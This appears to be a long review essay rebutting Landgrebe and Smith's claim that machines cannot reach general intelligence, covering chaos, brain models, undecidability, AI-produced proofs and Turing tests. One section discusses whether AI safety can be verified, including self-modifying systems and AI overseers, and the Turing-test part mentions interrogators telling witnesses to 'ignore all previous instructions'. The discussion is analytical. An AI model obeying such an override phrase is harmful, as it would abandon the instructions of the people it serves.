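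Landgrebe and Smith agree that this argument is flawed but deny that it is theirs. They even reject its first premise, that some complex systems cannot be adequately modelled. This must be a slip, because the premise is very nearly B2. The difficulty remains even if the argument isn't theirs, because their definition of AGI includes coping. If people cope without adequate models of the world, the lack of such models cannot by itself stop a machine from coping. Landgrebe and Smith would say that people can do this because they are complex systems themselves. That may be true, but it needs a separate argument.

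### Complex behaviour inside a computer

The book also makes a short argument that, if correct, would make all this unnecessary. It argues that whatever a computer runs is a process of the computer, and the computer is a logic system, so its programs can model only logic systems. Simon replies that this confuses a model with the thing it represents. A model doesn't need to share the properties of what it represents, as when a paper map represents an ocean.

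His example is the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, which takes place on a grid of cells, each either live or dead. At every step, a live cell stays alive if two or three of its eight neighbours are live, and otherwise dies. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its neighbours are live. The rules are simple, but the only general way to find out what a pattern will do is to run it. No algorithm can determine for every starting pattern whether it will eventually die out, because people can build a working computer out of Life patterns, and such an algorithm would solve the halting problem.

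Landgrebe and Smith answer that such programs only imitate some of the output of a complex system. They compare the programs to Penrose's tilings, patterns that never repeat although a simple procedure generates them. They say that ChatGPT's output likewise resembles a person's to some extent, but that this doesn't make ChatGPT a complex system. That is a reasonable way to use the term "complex system", but a machine that coped with the human world as well as people do would be an AGI by their definition whether or not it was one. Classifying computers as logic systems doesn't establish how closely their output can resemble a person's.

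### Machines that evolve

Schulz and Hastings, in *What is a machine?*, accept Landgrebe and Smith's case against intelligence on today's digital computers, but object that engineers might one day make something that evolves. They imagine an ancient civilisation of inorganic beings who learn to engineer simple, self-copying bacteria. Some of these bacteria reach Earth frozen in rock or ice and evolve into all the life here today. Humans would then be descended from machines, and machines would already rule the world.

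Schulz and Hastings consider this story highly improbable, but one coherent example is enough to refute the claim that AGI is impossible. The story would not be evidence against the claim that AGI will probably not happen soon.

They also say the book defines a machine as something whose output its engineers know and intend and whose behaviour a mathematical model can predict. They object that an intelligent artefact would, almost by definition, fail to meet this definition. Landgrebe and Smith reply that it appears nowhere in their book. They define a machine as a logic system that people plan and build to behave in an intended way. They argue that such a system cannot evolve because it has a fixed list of variables, and that the same would be true of any future device.

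That reply defends the book's title by narrowing its meaning. If only logic systems count as machines, an artefact that evolved intelligence would not be a machine, but people would still have to live with it. Landgrebe and Smith have a stronger objection, which is that nobody knows how to start such a process. Schulz and Hastings mention 3D printers that might copy themselves in space and a dish of about 800,000 human neurons that learned to play the video game Pong, but neither is close to an artificial lineage that evolves by itself.

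The philosopher Ragnar Fjelland, in *Computers will not acquire general intelligence* (2024), agrees with Landgrebe and Smith that emulating the brain would make sense only if the brain were a machine. He argues that organisms are not machines, and that nobody can model even an archaeum, a primitive single-celled organism in which more than 100,000 biomolecules interact. He disagrees only with their claim that machines will never rule the world, because he thinks technology can make people's abilities degenerate without being intelligent. Landgrebe and Smith grant that it can, giving the example of drivers who no longer learn to read maps, but they regard this as a subject for another book.

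The claim about single cells is too strong if it covers partial models. In 2012 Jonathan Karr, Markus Covert and colleagues simulated the life cycle of *Mycoplasma genitalium*, a bacterium with 525 genes. Their program correctly predicted whether the cell could survive losing a particular gene 79% of the time. The model is far from complete, but it is useful and covers a whole organism.

### From mathematics to practice

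These exchanges leave it unclear what kind of impossibility Landgrebe and Smith are claiming. In their 2022 book, they stated explicitly that nobody can find a solution "for a priori reasons of mathematics", as with the halting problem. A longer quotation in Astral Codex Ten's review adds that the reason is not any shortcoming of data, hardware, software "or human brains".

In their 2024 reply, Landgrebe and Smith write that the restriction comes from the foundations of people's mathematical skills, which are almost certainly biological. The second edition of the book and the 2026 paper still call AGI impossible for mathematical reasons. In the paper's discussion, however, Landgrebe and Smith defend what they call the "in-practice unobtainability" of the models, which they accept is compatible with a simulation being possible in principle. On the same page they describe their claim as "modal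 and universal", meaning that no machine *can* ever have general intelligence.

A claim about what people can obtain in practice doesn't support a conclusion that strong. Without a proof like the one for the halting problem, the claim that nobody will obtain a good enough model of the brain is a prediction about future scientists. Smith's remark in the University at Buffalo's 2022 announcement, "We are not holding our breath", also sounds more like a prediction than a theorem. The prediction may well be right, but its support comes from past failures and the general difficulty of the problem, and new results can weaken that support.

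If the limit is on human mathematical ability, it also matters whether people or AI systems do the mathematics. The AI-produced proofs of VP ≠ VNP show that the search for new mathematics no longer depends on people alone. A limit of human biology gives no reason to think, as Landgrebe and Smith do, that algorithms can't help with that search.

### Weather

The atmosphere is a good test of B2 because it is chaotic, sunlight drives it, and it never exactly repeats itself. Forecasters have long predicted it by solving the equations of moving air step by step. In 2023 Google DeepMind published GraphCast, a neural network that learned from 39 years of weather data without being given those equations. It predicts the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead from the current state and the state six hours ago, then feeds that prediction back in. Forty rounds make a ten-day forecast and take less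 than a minute. GraphCast beat the main physics-based model of the European forecasting centre, ECMWF, on 90% of 1,380 measures.

Such networks are now in daily use. ECMWF began running one alongside its physics-based model in February 2025, and in July it added a version that produces many alternative forecasts. The US weather agency, NOAA, followed in December 2025. It reported that its multi-forecast version stays accurate 18 to 24 hours further ahead than the older system, though its single-forecast network was worse at predicting the strength of tropical storms.

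Forecasts of the large-scale pressure pattern remain useful for about ten days. Most meteorologists put the limit for day-to-day weather at about two weeks, and chaos explains why better instruments cannot extend it indefinitely. In 1969 Edward Lorenz argued that errors grow faster at smaller scales. Suppose measuring the air more finely removes one layer of error and extends the forecast by two days, removing the next, finer layer adds one day, the next half a day, and so on. The total gain is 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, which never exceeds four days no matter how good the instruments become.

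In 2025 Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim found starting conditions from which the neural network GraphCast's forecasts stayed useful for more than 30 days. But they worked backwards from what the weather later did, which no forecaster can know in advance. In 2023 Tobias Selz and George Craig showed that a similar network does not magnify very small errors as quickly as the real atmosphere does, so these networks may make the weather look more predictable than it is.

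The book says, in a passage Rapaport quotes, that approximations of a complex system "will deviate exponentially from reality". This is true of a weather forecast left to run, so forecasters start again from new observations several times a day. An AGI could also correct its predictions by continuing to see and hear what happened, as people do when they look more than once while crossing a busy street.

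Good weather forecasts show that chaos and a constant supply of energy don't prevent useful models. They are weaker evidence about the property that matters most to Landgrebe and Smith, the appearance of new kinds of element, because forecasters use the same variables every day, including temperature, pressure, wind and humidity.

### Turbulence

Landgrebe and Smith also use turbulence as an example, and say that nobody can model it well enough to compute its flows. This is wrong for slow or small flows. Physicists have known the equations since the nineteenth century, and computers can simulate every eddy in such flows. The simulated eddies soon diverge from those in any particular experiment, but average speeds and forces agree well with measurements.

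Such calculations are limited by the computing they require, which grows roughly as the cube of the Reynolds number. That number rises in proportion to the speed and size of the flow, so a tenfold increase in speed takes about 1,000 times as much computing. Engineers don't have enough computing power to follow every eddy around an airliner, so they use simplified equations with corrections fitted to experiments. These work well for a plane in level flight and less well when it is close to stalling.

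Rapaport asked what turbulence has to do with thinking. Landgrebe and Smith answered that the brain's blood vessels are full of it, and that the brain's electrical activity has some features of turbulence. The point about blood is mostly mistaken. Flow in a pipe usually becomes turbulent at a Reynolds number of around 2,000, but the number in the brain's capillaries is far below 1. The electrical comparison is more serious, but it would rule out a useful model only if intelligence depended on the exact course of each swirl of activity.

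### Worms, flies and mice

Biologists published the wiring diagram of the worm *C. elegans* in 1986. In 2023 Francesco Randi, Andrew Leifer and colleagues used light to stimulate its neurons one at a time and recorded how the others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. The wiring diagram predicted the path of the signals poorly, partly because the neurons also release chemical messengers that reach cells they aren't directly connected to. A complete list of the worm's connections is therefore not enough to model its nervous system, as Landgrebe and Smith would expect. But the experiment supplied some of the missing information, and the measured responses predicted the worm's spontaneous neural activity better than the wiring did.

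In 2024 Mengdi Zhao and colleagues connected a model of 136 of the worm's neurons to a simulated body with muscles, and the simulated worm moved towards food in a zigzag, as real worms do. The model reproduces only one of the worm's many behaviours, so it is far from the complete model that would refute B2.

The fruit fly has several hundred times as many neurons, yet in some ways researchers have had more success with it. A map published in 2024 covers a whole adult brain, with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million connections. Philip Shiu and colleagues turned it into a simple simulation. Each model neuron adds up its incoming signals and fires when the total passes a threshold. The neurons differ only in their connections and in whether they excite or inhibit others. When the researchers switched on the neurons that detect sugar, the simulation predicted which other neurons would respond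 and which would make the fly extend its feeding tube. Experiments on live flies confirmed most of the predictions they tested.

Janne Lappalainen and colleagues modelled 64 types of neuron in the fly's visual system, also in 2024. The map showed which neurons were connected but not how strong every connection was, so they trained the network to detect motion in videos and let the training set the missing strengths. They used no recordings of brain activity. The model neurons behaved like the real ones measured in 26 earlier studies. In 2025 Sarah Pugliese and colleagues simulated the fly's nerve cord, its equivalent of a spinal cord, and identified a circuit of three neurons that may generate the rhythm of walking.

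These models predict reflexes and simple processing over short periods. They leave out most of what makes a fly's behaviour vary, including hunger, hormones and learning. Still, they are evidence against the view that a brain is so interconnected that predicting one part requires modelling the rest in full detail.

Researchers have come closest to matching the mouse brain by using models that don't copy its mechanism. In 2025 Eric Wang, Andreas Tolias and colleagues trained a neural network on about 900 minutes of recordings from the visual cortex of eight mice watching films. With a little extra data from a new mouse, the network could predict how that animal's neurons would respond to other films. It also predicted their responses to moving dots and patterns of noise, although it had been trained only on natural films. It could help to predict a neuron's anatomical type from the way the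 neuron responded, and the researchers checked these predictions under an electron microscope.

In Rapaport's terms, this network simulates the visual cortex rather than emulating it, because its internal layout doesn't follow the mouse's wiring. It is also a partial model. A mouse's neurons respond somewhat differently each time the mouse sees the same clip, and the network can predict only the part of the response that repeats. It covers only activity in the visual cortex while a mouse looks at a screen, and it cannot predict the mouse's behavior after the clip ends.

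## What the halting problem and Gödel's theorems leave open in practice

The model of the mouse's visual cortex is useful although incomplete. Many computer scientists similarly argue, in response to the halting problem and Gödel's theorems, that a method that fails on some inputs can still do most of what people want. Zhang writes that the theorems concern guarantees that cover every input, or proofs within one particular system, and "do not make every individual instance unsolvable".

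### All inputs and given instances

Hilbert's tenth problem, which asks whether a given polynomial equation has a whole-number solution, is undecidable, yet many equations are easy. The equation 6*x* + 9*y* = 20 has no solution, because 3 divides the left side for any whole *x* and *y* but does not divide 20. The equation *y*² = *x*³ − 2 has the solution *x* = 3, *y* = 5. An algorithm might handle most equations (Quanta Magazine, 2025). Matiyasevich's theorem means that every algorithm fails on some equation, but that equation may be different for each algorithm.

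Gödel's theorem has the same form, with axioms in place of algorithms. Every suitable set of axioms leaves some statement open, but other axioms can settle that statement. Some open statements are ones that people care about. In 1878 Georg Cantor conjectured that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers and smaller than the set of points on a line. Gödel and Paul Cohen later showed that the standard axioms of set theory, if consistent, can neither prove nor disprove this. No person or AI, however capable, will settle Cantor's question from those axioms, and mathematicians do not agree on which axiom to add.

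People who work by fixed rules have the same limits, and nobody has shown that human insight can answer every case of the halting problem.

Zhang also discusses the length of the shortest program that prints a given text. No algorithm can calculate this for every text, but a computer can often find a short program. For example, a few hundred characters of code are enough to print the first million digits of π. It is difficult to prove that no shorter program would do, because a shorter candidate may still be running, and there may be no way to tell whether it will eventually print the text.

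Bulin (2025), in *Systemic Constraints of Undecidability*, takes the opposite view, that undecidability spreads from a system to every part the system needs. He proves that if no algorithm computes a function, but ordinary calculation could produce it from the output of some part, then no algorithm computes the part's function either. This is correct, since combining computable functions always gives a computable function, but it concerns whole functions with infinitely many inputs. Bulin then concludes that scientists cannot, in general, approximate such a system by modelling its parts. This doesn't follow, because a part may have no algorithm that covers every input and still be easy to predict on the inputs that occur.

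### The fifth Busy Beaver

The halting problem provides a good test of the reply. In 1962 the mathematician Tibor Radó invented a contest for Turing machines that use two symbols and start on a blank tape. Only finitely many machines have a given number of states *n*, so one of those that eventually stop must run the longest. The number of steps it takes is the Busy Beaver value BB(*n*). Anyone who knows BB(*n*) can find out whether one of these *n*-state machines ever stops by running it for that many steps, because a machine still running after that will never stop. An algorithm that calculated BB(*n*) for every *n* would therefore solve an undecidable problem, so none exists.

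Each value is still a single number that people can try to find. The first four are 1, 6, 21 and 107. In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that stops after 47,176,870 steps. To prove that this was the record, somebody had to show that each of the nearly 17 trillion other five-state machines either stops within that many steps or runs forever.

An online collaboration called bbchallenge, which Tristan Stérin started in 2022, finished the work in 2024. Many of the machines are copies of one another with the states relabelled, or have rules they never use, so the final proof had to deal with only 181,385,789. A contributor known as mxdys wrote the proof in Coq, a proof-checking language. General methods settled nearly all the machines, for instance by detecting that a machine repeats the same pattern further and further along the tape. A few needed individual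 proofs. One of these runs for about 10⁵¹ steps before it settles into a pattern that repeats every 8.5 billion steps, so nobody could have discovered the pattern by running the machine.

The proof settles halting for all five-state machines on a blank tape, but not on every other starting tape. It also gives no method for six-state machines, of which there are about 60 quadrillion. In June 2025 mxdys found a six-state machine that stops after more than 2↑↑↑5 steps. That number is a tower of powers (2 to the power of 2 to the power of 2, and so on) whose height is the value of another tower of 65,536 twos. Nobody can run the machine for that long, but researchers know it stops because they worked out how the pattern on its tape grows.

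Another six-state machine, called Antihydra, is harder to analyse. It starts with the number 8 and repeatedly multiplies by 1.5, rounding down, which gives 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60 and so on. It stops if the odd numbers ever outnumber the even ones by more than two to one. If odd and even numbers turn up about equally often, as they seem to, it will almost certainly run forever. When the collaboration published its full account of the fifth value in September 2025, nobody had proved this, and the sixth value was still unknown.

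Gödel's theorem guarantees that the standard axioms of set theory cannot determine every value in the busy beaver sequence. In 2023 Johannes Riebel described a machine with 745 states that searches for a contradiction in those axioms and stops if it finds one. If the axioms are consistent, the machine never stops, but the axioms cannot prove that. They therefore cannot establish the value of BB(745) either, which would require stronger axioms.

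### Programs that check whether other programs stop

Programmers care about more ordinary programs than these. For example, Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers divides one by the other, then divides the divisor by the remainder, and repeats until the remainder is 0. For 48 and 18, the remainders are 12, 6 and 0. The remainder gets smaller each time and cannot fall below zero, so the program must stop for all of the infinitely many possible inputs.

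Automatic termination provers search for a quantity that behaves like the remainder. In 2006 Byron Cook and colleagues at Microsoft described one called Terminator, which could analyse pieces of Windows device drivers more than 20,000 lines long. A driver is the software that operates a piece of hardware, and one that never finishes its task can freeze the computer. Terminator cannot give an answer for every program, but programmers usually have some reason to expect a loop to end, and the prover often finds that reason.

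Researchers compare such tools in an annual software verification competition. A tool earns two points for correctly reporting that a program always stops and one point for correctly reporting that it may not. It loses 32 points for wrongly reporting that a program always stops and nothing for giving no answer, so guessing is a bad strategy. In January 2026 Oren Sultan, Peter O'Hearn and colleagues tested language models on C programs from the 2025 competition. When the researchers combined several answers to each question, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 would have ranked just behind the best specialised tool. The models did worse on longer programs and often failed to give a valid proof when their verdict was correct.

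### Proving that an AI is safe

These tools must sometimes fail or give no answer, and so must any tool for checking whether AI systems are safe. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can correctly tell for every program whether its behaviour is safe. Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that, as a result, no general AI can have a lasting guarantee of safety.

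Melo and colleagues propose building only AI systems that are certain to stop, which would let engineers, in principle, check every possible run. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that this works for one fixed, finite system, although it could take far too long. He objects that no algorithm can do the same for all finite systems at once. This follows from Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no algorithm can list all the logical statements that are true in every finite structure.

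He then considers systems that rewrite their own code, where no algorithm can always tell whether the next version of a safe system will also be safe. He argues that an AI overseer would not help, because it would have to be general itself to check a general AI, and would then need its own overseer. He concludes that only a system that has stopped changing in any important way can have a lasting certificate of safety, and that such a system is no longer general.

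The last conclusion does not follow from the theorems. They rule out a checker that works for every program, but an engineer can choose a design that is easy to check. Suppose a program can run any other program you give it but deletes every 7 from the output before printing. It is as general as a computer can be, yet its design guarantees that it will never print a 7.

Engineers can treat self-modification similarly. They can let a system install a new version only if it comes with a proof of safety that a small, fixed checker accepts. The checker will reject some safe versions because nobody has found a proof for them, but if it works correctly, it will never accept a version that violates the definition of safety. Gumbau Mezquita thinks such methods sacrifice generality because they limit how the system can change. That is true in his sense of "general", but it does not show that such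 a system would be less capable than people, which is what matters for AGI as Landgrebe and Smith define it.

Proofs of this kind already exist for restricted designs. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues proved that seL4, the core of an operating system, meets its specification. The proof is about 200,000 lines long, for a program of about 8,700 lines of C code. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved some properties of small neural networks designed to help aircraft avoid collisions, each with 300 artificial neurons. They also proved that checking such properties is NP-hard, so the time needed may rise steeply for larger networks.

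A single forward pass of a language model always finishes, so the halting problem does not prevent engineers from proving things about it. The main obstacles are the model's size and the lack of an exact definition of "safe". It is possible to prove that a program never prints a 7 because printing a 7 is exactly defined, but nobody can define "never helps anyone commit a crime" that precisely. Testing does not require such a definition, but Gumbau Mezquita is right that no finite set of tests can rule out bad behaviour on untested inputs.

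### NP-hard problems that computers solve anyway

Finding values that make a logical formula true is NP-hard, but modern solvers rarely have to check every row of the truth table. A solver gives one variable a value and works out what this forces other variables to be. If it reaches a contradiction, it identifies the choices that caused the contradiction and adds a condition that forbids that combination. In a formula with 1,000 variables, ruling out one combination of three values eliminates 2⁹⁹⁷ rows.

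Chip designers and programmers routinely use such solvers on formulas with millions of variables. Amazon reported in 2022 that its cloud service used related programs to answer a billion questions a day, such as whether a customer's settings would let strangers read private files.

Mathematicians use them too. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a solver to try to colour each whole number red or blue so that no three numbers with *a*² + *b*² = *c*², such as 3, 4 and 5, all have the same colour. This is possible for the numbers up to 7,824, but the solver proved it impossible for the numbers up to 7,825. There are about 10²³⁵⁵ ways to colour that many numbers. The calculation took two days on 800 processors and produced a 200-terabyte proof.

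The same solvers can struggle with a formula stating that 20 pigeons fit into 19 holes with one pigeon per hole, which is obviously impossible. The standard solvers in effect use a simple form of reasoning called resolution, and in 1985 Armin Haken proved that the number of steps resolution needs to show this impossibility grows exponentially with the number of holes. Other proof methods need far fewer steps, so this limit applies to resolution and not to computers in general.

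Cryptographers need problems that are hard for every method on nearly every instance. The security of RSA, a widely used encryption system, depends on the difficulty of finding the two prime factors of a large number. In 2020 researchers factored a 250-digit number, which took about 2,700 years of processor time across many machines. Common RSA keys have 617 digits, and by the usual formula for the best published method, factoring one would take hundreds of billions of times as much work.

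Nobody has proved that factoring must be slow, so a better algorithm could remove this barrier. Zhang describes November 2026 reports of AI attacks on RSA keys of this size but notes that no laboratory had publicly demonstrated one. By then, Anthropic's models had helped improve attacks on a proposed signature system and a weakened version of a standard cipher, but neither attack affected systems in use.

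Zhang asks whether undecidable problems could provide a safer basis for encryption. They cannot do so directly, because the secret key in a usable system has a limited length, and an attacker with unlimited time could test every possible key. Finding the key is therefore a decidable problem, and the system's security depends on how much computation that takes.

### AI and the Riemann hypothesis

People have most often expected Gödel's theorem to stop machines in mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI published AI-produced results on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company had given its model about 4,000 problems and counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved. Computer-checked proofs accompanied 42% of them. OpenAI soon withdrew three other proofs and repaired 14. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average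 result took as much computing as about three hours of work by ChatGPT Pro.

The model failed on about nine in ten problems. We cannot tell from such a failure whether a problem is merely difficult or cannot be proved or disproved from the usual axioms.

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is about the zeta function. For numbers *s* greater than 1 this is the sum

ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

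and mathematicians extend it to nearly all complex numbers. The hypothesis is that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, the function is zero only at points on one particular line, where the real part of *s* is ½. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, explains that this gives the best possible control over how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value.

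In August, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) described a failed attempt by the company's model Claude to prove the hypothesis. The attempt did raise the proven minimum proportion of zeros on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%. In October, OpenAI's model proved that no zero has a real part above ⅞. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a full proof, which he had found with Claude.

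The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean, a proof-checking language, with no version for human readers. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the code was correct and proved the right statement. Within a week, Anthropic staff and Claude had rewritten it in about 76,000 lines. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that six checking programs accepted the short version and that it relies only on Lean's three standard axioms.

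The proof also settled a case of the halting problem. Some years earlier, Yuri Matiyasevich, Stefan O'Rear and Scott Aaronson had described a 744-state Turing machine that halts if and only if the Riemann hypothesis is false. Running the machine could never have shown that it runs forever, but the proof showed that it does.

### Why this does not refute Gödel

Gödel's theorem implies that Lean's axioms, if consistent, can neither prove nor disprove some statements. The Riemann hypothesis turned out not to be one of them, since Claude and Alpöge found a proof of 76,000 lines. A program that listed every possible proof in order of length would also have found one eventually, but the number of possible texts of that length has millions of digits, so no such search could have finished in practice. Claude and Alpöge searched far more selectively, which Gödel's theorem does not rule out.

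The second incompleteness theorem still affected how people checked the proof. Two of the checking programs come with a proof that they cannot accept a false proof, but the Lean and Mathlib communities note that this guarantee is "relative to set theory", so it depends on trusting another formal system.

The result also does not refute Lucas, who argued only that each machine has a Gödel sentence it cannot prove. It is stronger evidence against Penrose's view that mathematical understanding depends on something no computer can do. Penrose could answer that a mathematician supplied the understanding. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a report that Alpöge guided Claude through months of repeated work. According to the same report, however, most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt.

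### Limits that AI has found and removed

Some of the new theorems set limits on what computers can do. Leech and colleagues describe an AI-generated proof that no algorithm can tell, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. This extends Matiyasevich's result about whole numbers. The proof depends on two other new theorems from the same release.

A more practical limit comes from the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. A unique game is a puzzle with many unknowns, each of which can take one of *k* values. Every condition links two unknowns, and the value of either determines what the other must be. If all the conditions can hold together, the puzzle is easy, because you can try each value for one unknown and follow the links. Khot conjectured that it becomes NP-hard when some conditions must fail. If he is right and P does not equal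 NP, then for large enough *k*, no fast algorithm can always tell, for example, a puzzle in which 99% of the conditions can hold together from one in which not even 1% can.

OpenAI's model proved the Unique Games Conjecture, and the October release included a computer-checked version of the proof. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reports that three computer scientists rushed to publish a milestone result when they heard rumours of the proof. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, explains that the conjecture implies many optimisation problems are NP-hard to approximate even slightly better than existing methods do.

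For instance, a manager might want to divide employees between two buildings so as to separate as many pairs of enemies as possible. A method from 1995 always separates at least 87.8% as many pairs as the best division would. A computer has now found a proof that guaranteeing even 88% is NP-hard. This limit applies to every computer, but only in the worst case, and a program may do much better with the staff of a real company.

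AI has also found the exact limit on how fast two *n* × *n* tables of numbers can be multiplied. The method taught in schools takes about *n*³ steps. In October OpenAI's model found one that takes about *n*^(9/4), and in November it proved that no method can have a lower exponent. For large tables, doubling *n* therefore multiplies the work by about 4.8 with the best method and by 8 with the school method. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, writes that he had never expected such a proof to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP.

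AI removed a suspected barrier in linear programming, the task of finding the best choice under simple numerical constraints, such as the cheapest diet that provides enough of every nutrient. Fast methods have existed since 1979, but the number of arithmetic steps they need depends partly on how many digits the numbers have. Researchers did not know whether there could be a "strongly polynomial" method, in which the number of steps depends only on the number of variables and constraints. On 24 November OpenAI released one that its AI had found.

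OpenAI's model had removed another suspected barrier in October by disproving the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which conjectures that the time needed to find values that make a logical formula true must, in the worst case, grow exponentially with the number of variables. The new algorithm's running time grows more slowly. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that this does not show that P equals NP, because the time could still grow faster than any polynomial. The algorithm also makes no practical difference, because it improves on trying every possibility only for formulas too large for any computer to store. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that such a formula would need at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables or clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits.

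## Predicted failures and actual results in conversation, driving and paid work

A computer can check a proof, so a machine doing mathematics has an exact target. Landgrebe and Smith's predictions are mostly about activities without one, such as talking to a stranger or driving across a city. Some of these predictions are several years old and can now be compared with actual results.

### What the 2019 paper ruled out

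In December 2019, Landgrebe and Smith argued that nobody can program a machine to "master human dialogue behaviour in its full generality". They exempted narrow tasks, such as answering customers' questions or booking a haircut by telephone. For general dialogue, they said the machine must talk aloud for any length of time, see the other speaker, take the initiative and never require special effort. They wrote that meeting this standard would be strong evidence of AGI. They also rejected Turing's own test as a criterion at the time, so their stricter standard was not a response to language models passing it.

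The paper also makes narrower claims that are easier to check. Landgrebe and Smith called it "magical thinking" to expect more storage and computing power to produce proper use of language, at least until someone proposed a new type of mathematical model. They added that far more data would not be enough either. The most advanced language model they discussed was OpenAI's GPT-2, which had correctly answered 4.1% of a set of factual questions, such as which US state is the largest. Today's chatbots are transformers, like GPT-2. Developers have added new kinds of training, including feedback from people, but much of the improvement came from more data and computing power. This prediction was wrong unless "proper use" means the full standard for dialogue.

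They also wrote that in nearly all situations a machine would lack the context it needs even to work out what a pronoun refers to. One of their examples is "The salmon caught the smelt because it was quick", followed by a sentence in which an otter catches "it" because "it" was slow. Researchers already had a standard set of 273 similar puzzles, called Winograd schemas. In one, a trophy does not fit into a suitcase because "it" is too large, and the program has to say which object "it" refers to. In 2019 a program solved about 90% of the set, slightly fewer than people do.

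A third claim was that most people talking to a machine would quickly sense that something was wrong with it. Turing tests check this directly.

### Typed conversations

In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) had interrogators exchange typed messages with a person and a machine at the same time, on a split screen. The participants were 126 undergraduates and 158 people recruited online, who took turns as interrogator and human witness. After at most five minutes, the interrogator had to choose which witness was the person. Jones and Bergen analysed 1,023 games, with a median of eight messages each.

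Jones and Bergen gave some of the models a "persona", instructing them to write like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The others received only basic instructions to convince the interrogator that they were human. As a control, they included ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows simple rules. Interrogators guessing at random would have chosen ELIZA as the human half the time. A later experiment used 15-minute games and 205 new participants. The table shows how often interrogators took the machine for the person.

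| Machine | 5 minutes | 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, with persona | 73% | not tested |
| GPT-5, with persona | not tested | 59% |
| Llama 3.1, with persona | 56% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1, no persona | 38% | not tested |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 36% | not tested |
| ELIZA | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 21% | not tested |

So most people did not recognize the better chatbots as machines, at least in writing. In 2019 Landgrebe and Smith had criticized chatbots for becoming more incoherent as a conversation went on. But in the 15-minute games, interrogators who exchanged more messages were no better at spotting the machine.

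But the interrogators did not make the test very hard. They made small talk in 61% of the five-minute games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Interrogators were most accurate when they typed something bizarre or tried a known trick, such as telling the witness to ignore all previous instructions. Some correctly identified the human because that witness did not know something. Jones and Bergen suggest that the test measures how humanlike a machine seems, which is not the same as intelligence. They did not try expert interrogators, rewards for accuracy or conversations lasting hours.

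GPT-4.5's 73% is also strange, because interrogators who could not tell a machine from a person would choose the machine half the time. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) argues that no machine should score higher than 50%. An interrogator who knew about the pattern could usually have identified the person by choosing the witness who seemed less human. Jones and Bergen answer that people also differ in how human they seem, because interrogators compare each witness with their own idea of a person. They add that the human witnesses might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if someone had told them to act like an introverted 19-year-old.

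A stricter experiment had the opposite result. In *A Rigorous Turing Test*, Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025) brought participants to a university, put the interrogator in a separate room and set no time limit. Interrogators identified the machine, GPT-4-Turbo, in 36 of 37 games, after about 14 minutes on average. For comparison, the researchers also ran the party game from which Turing developed his test, in which a man pretends to be a woman. Interrogators were right in only 16 of those 37 games. A machine passes this test if interrogators do no better against it than against the man, so GPT-4-Turbo clearly failed.

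Time is probably not the main reason for the difference. Temtsin and colleagues found that longer games were not more accurate, and GPT-5 and Llama both lasted 15 minutes in the other experiment. But GPT-4-Turbo is older than any of the language models in the table, and its instructions were to write in formal language. GPT-4o, which is slightly newer, also did badly without a persona. Temtsin and colleagues think their result may hold for other language models because progress has been incremental, but the success of GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 is evidence against this.

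Turing predicted in 1950 that in about fifty years, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of correctly identifying the machine after five minutes of questioning. Interrogators were right 27% of the time against GPT-4.5, so this came true about 25 years late. In 1952 he said it would take at least 100 years for a machine to pass his test.

### Spoken conversations

Landgrebe and Smith's standard requires speech, where machines have done worse. In *Human or Machine?*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) recorded 28 people talking with nine voice systems, usually for 20 to 60 seconds. They played these recordings, mixed with recordings of two people talking, to 397 listeners, who judged whether the second speaker was human. Listeners judged the systems to be human 7% to 31% of the time, depending on the system, and real people to be human 87% of the time in English and 70% in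 Chinese.

The experimenters had made the task easier for the machines. They evened out the pauses between speakers and left out many of the human conversations in which people interrupted each other, because many voice systems cannot imitate interruptions. Landgrebe and Smith had named both difficulties in 2019, writing that a machine would struggle to judge the right length for a pause, and that it was "not conceivable" that anyone could model the interpretation of people talking over each other. Voice systems that can listen while they speak still often get confused when both sides talk at once.

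Landgrebe and Smith mainly expected machines to fail at meaning, because so much of what people mean depends on context and goes unsaid. But when Li and colleagues had people rate the recordings on 18 features, the machines came close to human speakers in logical coherence and in remembering what had been said. They sounded artificial because of their regular rhythm, weak emotion and lack of "ums" and breaths. A recording of under a minute gives misunderstandings little time to build up, so this is only weak evidence that the systems could follow a long conversation. The judgements also date from before mid-September 2025, and the systems included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, which their developers have since replaced.

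### What would count against the claim about dialogue

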